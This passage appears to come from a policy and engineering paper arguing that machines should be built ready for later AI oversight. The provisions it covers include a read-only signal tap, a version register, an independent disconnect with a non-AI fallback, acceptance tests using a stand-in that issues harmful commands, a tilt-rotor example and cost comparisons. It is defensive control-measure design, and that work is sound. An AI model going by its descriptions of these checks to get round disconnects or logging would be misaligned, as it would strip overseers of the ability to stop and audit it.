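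**Read-only tap.** Most of the cost of adding a tap later is in running wires, so the builder should run them while the panels are open. The wires should carry the main sensor readings, the actuator commands and the actuators' measured positions. In *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems*, Faruk and Abdullah (2026) give some evidence for keeping such a connection separate from the original software. They added a language model to an old web program in several ways. A separate process that only read the program's data caused no measurable delay, while calls written into the program itself added about half a second to each request. They timed only one small program on one computer, so the result is suggestive at best for a plant controller.

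A **common clock** belongs in the set on any platform with more than one log. After any accident, with or without AI, investigators need logs whose clocks match, so *p* is close to 1.

A **version register** is the platform's own list of the software and settings in each of its controllers, with a hash for each. It is cheap to include in new equipment and useful for ordinary maintenance. Adding it later may require new software for every controller, including some whose manufacturers have gone out of business.

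The tap's wires need to end at a protected log port. A capped connector with a published signal list is enough. The owner can buy the recorder later, when storage will probably be cheaper and someone will know what to record.

**Independent disconnect with fallback.** This is the most expensive provision to retrofit, because it touches the command path and may require new safety approval, and omitting it can also cause the greatest loss. Rolling back to an earlier version of the AI is a poor substitute. In simulated robot tests, Qin and colleagues found that rollback worked in only 79.8% of the cases where a new version's behaviour drifted after activation. The fallback should be a controller that works without AI, which most new platforms still have. If the AI can only ever advise a person, the owner can leave the disconnect out.

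**Replaceable keys.** A capped connector needs no keys. If the builder supplies a live port that accepts commands, the owner must be able to replace its keys. Under a minimal set of provisions, the builder can avoid this expense by leaving the port unpowered and putting security in a gateway added later.

**Spare power and computing capacity.** Space, electrical power and cooling remain useful for decades, but a spare processor bought in 2026 would be badly out of date by 2041. Sharing the existing computer is also risky. When Faruk and Abdullah ran a language model as a separate process on the same computer as the old program, the program took about one and a half times as long to respond. An owner should expect to add a separate computer, reserve room for it and provide the wiring, which the older F-16s' spare card slots lacked.

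**Documentation rights** cost least while several suppliers are still competing for the sale. According to GAO, programmes that answered a 2023 Defense Department survey found modular design costly on existing systems, partly because they had to buy the rights to interface data.

### The minimal set and how to test it

Six items remain after this sorting. An inspector can test all of them before anyone chooses an AI by using a *stand-in*, a small computer that sends scripted commands in place of the model.

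| Provision | What the builder supplies | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and rights | The name, unit, range and timing of every signal, with permission to share them with other suppliers | An engineer from another company decodes a sample recording using only the documents |
| Common clock | One time source for every device that keeps a log | An inspector sends the same pulse to several devices and compares the logged times, then repeats the test a month later |
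| Version register | A list of the software and settings in each controller, with hashes | An inspector loads an altered file under the old version name, and the register shows a new hash |
| Read-only tap and log port | Wires from sensors, actuator commands and position sensors to a capped connector | Another supplier's recorder captures a staged fault, and signals sent into the port move nothing |
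| Disconnect and fallback | A selector on the command path, with one input for the ordinary controller and one left empty | The stand-in sends harmful commands at the worst moment, and the platform stays within safe limits after disconnection |
| Space, power and cooling | Room and supply for a recorder, a gateway and a separate computer | An electric heater drawing the reserved power runs for a day, and nothing nearby overheats |

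On the heated tank, the inspector would plug the stand-in into the selector's empty input and have it open the steam valve fully. The operator would wait for the alarm and then switch back to the ordinary controller. The tank passes if it stays below 95 °C and the valve moves smoothly from its current position. The inspector then repeats the test with the stand-in frozen, and again with its cable unplugged.

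The unplugged test guards against a failure that Faruk and Abdullah observed. When they made the language model fail, the old program raised no error and kept sending responses that looked successful but lacked the AI's part. A plant could lose its AI's output in the same way without anyone noticing, so the inspector should also check that an alarm sounds.

Equipment that passes its tests at the factory may not work 15 years later. The owner should repeat the tests before an AI first takes control, and test the disconnect and fallback again after any large change to the model. Qin and colleagues propose an upgrade procedure that checks whether the existing fallback and safe-stop arrangements would still work with a new version before admitting it.

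### The set on a new tilt-rotor aircraft

The US Army has already considered interfaces in buying its Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a tiltrotor. An Army analysis found that the service couldn't afford its planned aircraft fleet unless maintenance became cheaper. According to GAO, the programme therefore studied what made existing aircraft expensive to run, and judged competing bids partly on the quality of their modular design. These goals concern cost, so the Army would have to specify the oversight provisions separately.

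The tap would need to carry the pilots' control inputs, the commands to the rotors and control surfaces, and their measured positions, including the angle of tilt. On a modern aircraft the flight control computers should already have most of these readings, so the builder would mainly need to provide a documented output. The version register would cover every computer on the data bus. The builder would also reserve a powered and cooled bay for the recorder and the AI's own computer.

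The disconnect belongs where the AI's commands would enter the flight control computer. The pilot could then disconnect the AI without losing the computer, as in the modified F-16s of the VENOM programme. The worst moment to disconnect is probably halfway through the tilt, when the rotors and the wing each carry part of the weight. The fallback has to complete the tilt or reverse it, depending on speed and height. A simulator test could have the stand-in for the AI command a steep descent at that moment, without telling the pilots when to expect it. The aircraft would pass if even the slowest pilot recovered above a set height.

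The break-even formula can also give a spending limit. Suppose the tilt-rotor would need a retrofit in 15 years at about $590,000 per aircraft, the price of the B-52's recorders. With *p*·*q* at 0.4, a discount rate of 7%, and no upkeep or losses, the Army could justify spending up to about $85,000 per aircraft now. But the B-52 is a much older design, and if the retrofit cost only $150,000, the limit would be about $22,000. Bell won the contract to develop the tilt-rotor in 2022, so adding a requirement now would cost more than including it in the original request for bids.

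### The case against early requirements

The most serious objection is that regulators will prepare for the wrong thing. Britain's carbon capture readiness rule of 2009 required developers of large new power stations to keep space for capture equipment and to show that they could add it later. The UK government's *Decarbonisation readiness call for evidence* later proposed letting developers prepare for hydrogen fuel instead, because capture could be impractical for smaller plants and those that run only when demand is high. The government's *Decarbonisation readiness consultation government response* adopted that choice. Space reserved for capture equipment may have no use in a plant that burns hydrogen.

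A minimal set that covers only the platform's physical signals reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An AI might rely on cameras its supplier adds, and no wire installed earlier would carry those images. The tap would still record the AI's commands and what the platform did, but an investigator would have to get the model's inputs from the supplier.

Obsolescence is a weaker objection to simple equipment than to complex equipment. Plants still use Modbus almost 50 years after its introduction, and an engineer can usually convert a documented electrical signal for a newer recorder. An encrypted network interface from 2026 would be much more likely to need replacing. The set therefore includes wires and capped connectors but not the electronics, which are fitted later.

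Equipment that nobody uses can also fail without anyone noticing. If 2% of unused connectors corrode or break each year, a third will have failed after 20 years, which alone would bring *q* down to 0.67. Annual tests would find the failures, but they add to *M*, and $200 a year was enough to outweigh the recorder's benefit in the 20-year case. Testing only during major overhauls is a reasonable compromise. The selector on the command path needs more care, because a fault there could interrupt the ordinary controller. If a builder can't make the selector reliable, the platform is safer without it until someone proposes an AI that would issue commands.

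A single requirement for all machines would also waste money on those that never receive AI. If only a fifth of aircraft ever needed the $5,209 equipment, owners would spend about $26,000 for every aircraft that used it, which is more than the $25,000 retrofit even before discounting. Regulators should therefore estimate *p* separately for each type of platform and exempt types with short lives or little prospect of AI control.

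GAO describes a pair of weather satellites for which the Space Force rejected modular design because replacing parts after launch would cost too much. With no realistic prospect of new hardware, most of the provisions would be wasted. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellites could reuse modular components, a benefit left out when costs are calculated for a single unit. However, operators can often send new software to a satellite in orbit. If that software were an AI, nobody could go up to install a disconnect, so the disconnect would have to be in place at launch.

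### Waiting until someone installs AI

A triggered rule avoids spending on machines that never receive AI, and the owner who benefits from the AI pays for the equipment. The rule's cost depends on how many machines eventually need it.

Suppose there are 1,000 machines at the recorder prices, a need arises in ten years and the discount rate is 7%. Under a mixed option, the builder would install $500 of wiring and connectors to cut the later cost from $25,000 to $10,000. If the early equipment always fits and there are no other costs, the present values are as follows.

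| Machines that later need the interface | Full equipment at build | Retrofit when triggered | Wiring at build, equipment when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5.2 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |
| 20% | $5.2 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 60% | $5.2 million | $7.6 million | $3.6 million |

The mixed option is cheapest once about 7% of the machines need the interface. The $500 and $10,000 are assumptions, but the result holds over a wide range of values because cheap wiring wastes little money on machines that never use it. A regulator could improve on these figures by calculating lifetime costs for several levels of preparation under different assumptions about AI. *Capture-ready coal plants* (2007) made a similar calculation for power stations over 40 years and a wide range of carbon prices.

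The table leaves out losses during the retrofit, which can take years, as it has for collision avoidance on the older F-16s. A strict triggered rule can keep the AI switched off until the interfaces pass their tests. The owner loses the AI's benefits while waiting, but nobody has to rely on an AI without a working override. The rule would also give owners who expect to use AI a reason to prepare voluntarily.

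Strict rules are hard to maintain when people need the machine urgently. GAO reports that Navy officials left modular design out of the first version of a hypersonic missile, Conventional Prompt Strike, because they had to meet an urgent request. Engineers already had a non-modular design for the part that flies at hypersonic speed, and changing it would have taken too long. A short-staffed hospital could similarly press a regulator to allow an AI-controlled ventilator before its disconnect was ready.

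A regulator also has to decide what evidence is enough to act on. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that regulators often wait to meet some burden of proof before deciding, and that a failure in an AI system connected to critical infrastructure can spread quickly to other systems. That is a good reason to tie the trigger to an event an inspector can observe, such as the installation of an AI, rather than to a finding that the AI is dangerous.

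Even without a perfect definition of AI, the trigger could apply whenever a source other than the platform's approved controllers becomes able to send a command, change a set point or supply an estimate that a controller acts on without a person's approval. It should also apply when a supplier replaces an approved controller's program with a learned model, which might otherwise look like a routine update. The version register would help enforce this, because an inspector could see that the software had changed and ask what the new version does.

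Existing machines have already left the factory, so the requirement has to apply at a later point. The UK government's *Decarbonisation readiness* (2023) consultation covers power stations undergoing substantial refurbishment as well as new ones. An oversight rule could similarly require the wiring at the next overhaul that exposes the relevant parts. It should require documentation before the overhaul, because the supplier may be gone by then.
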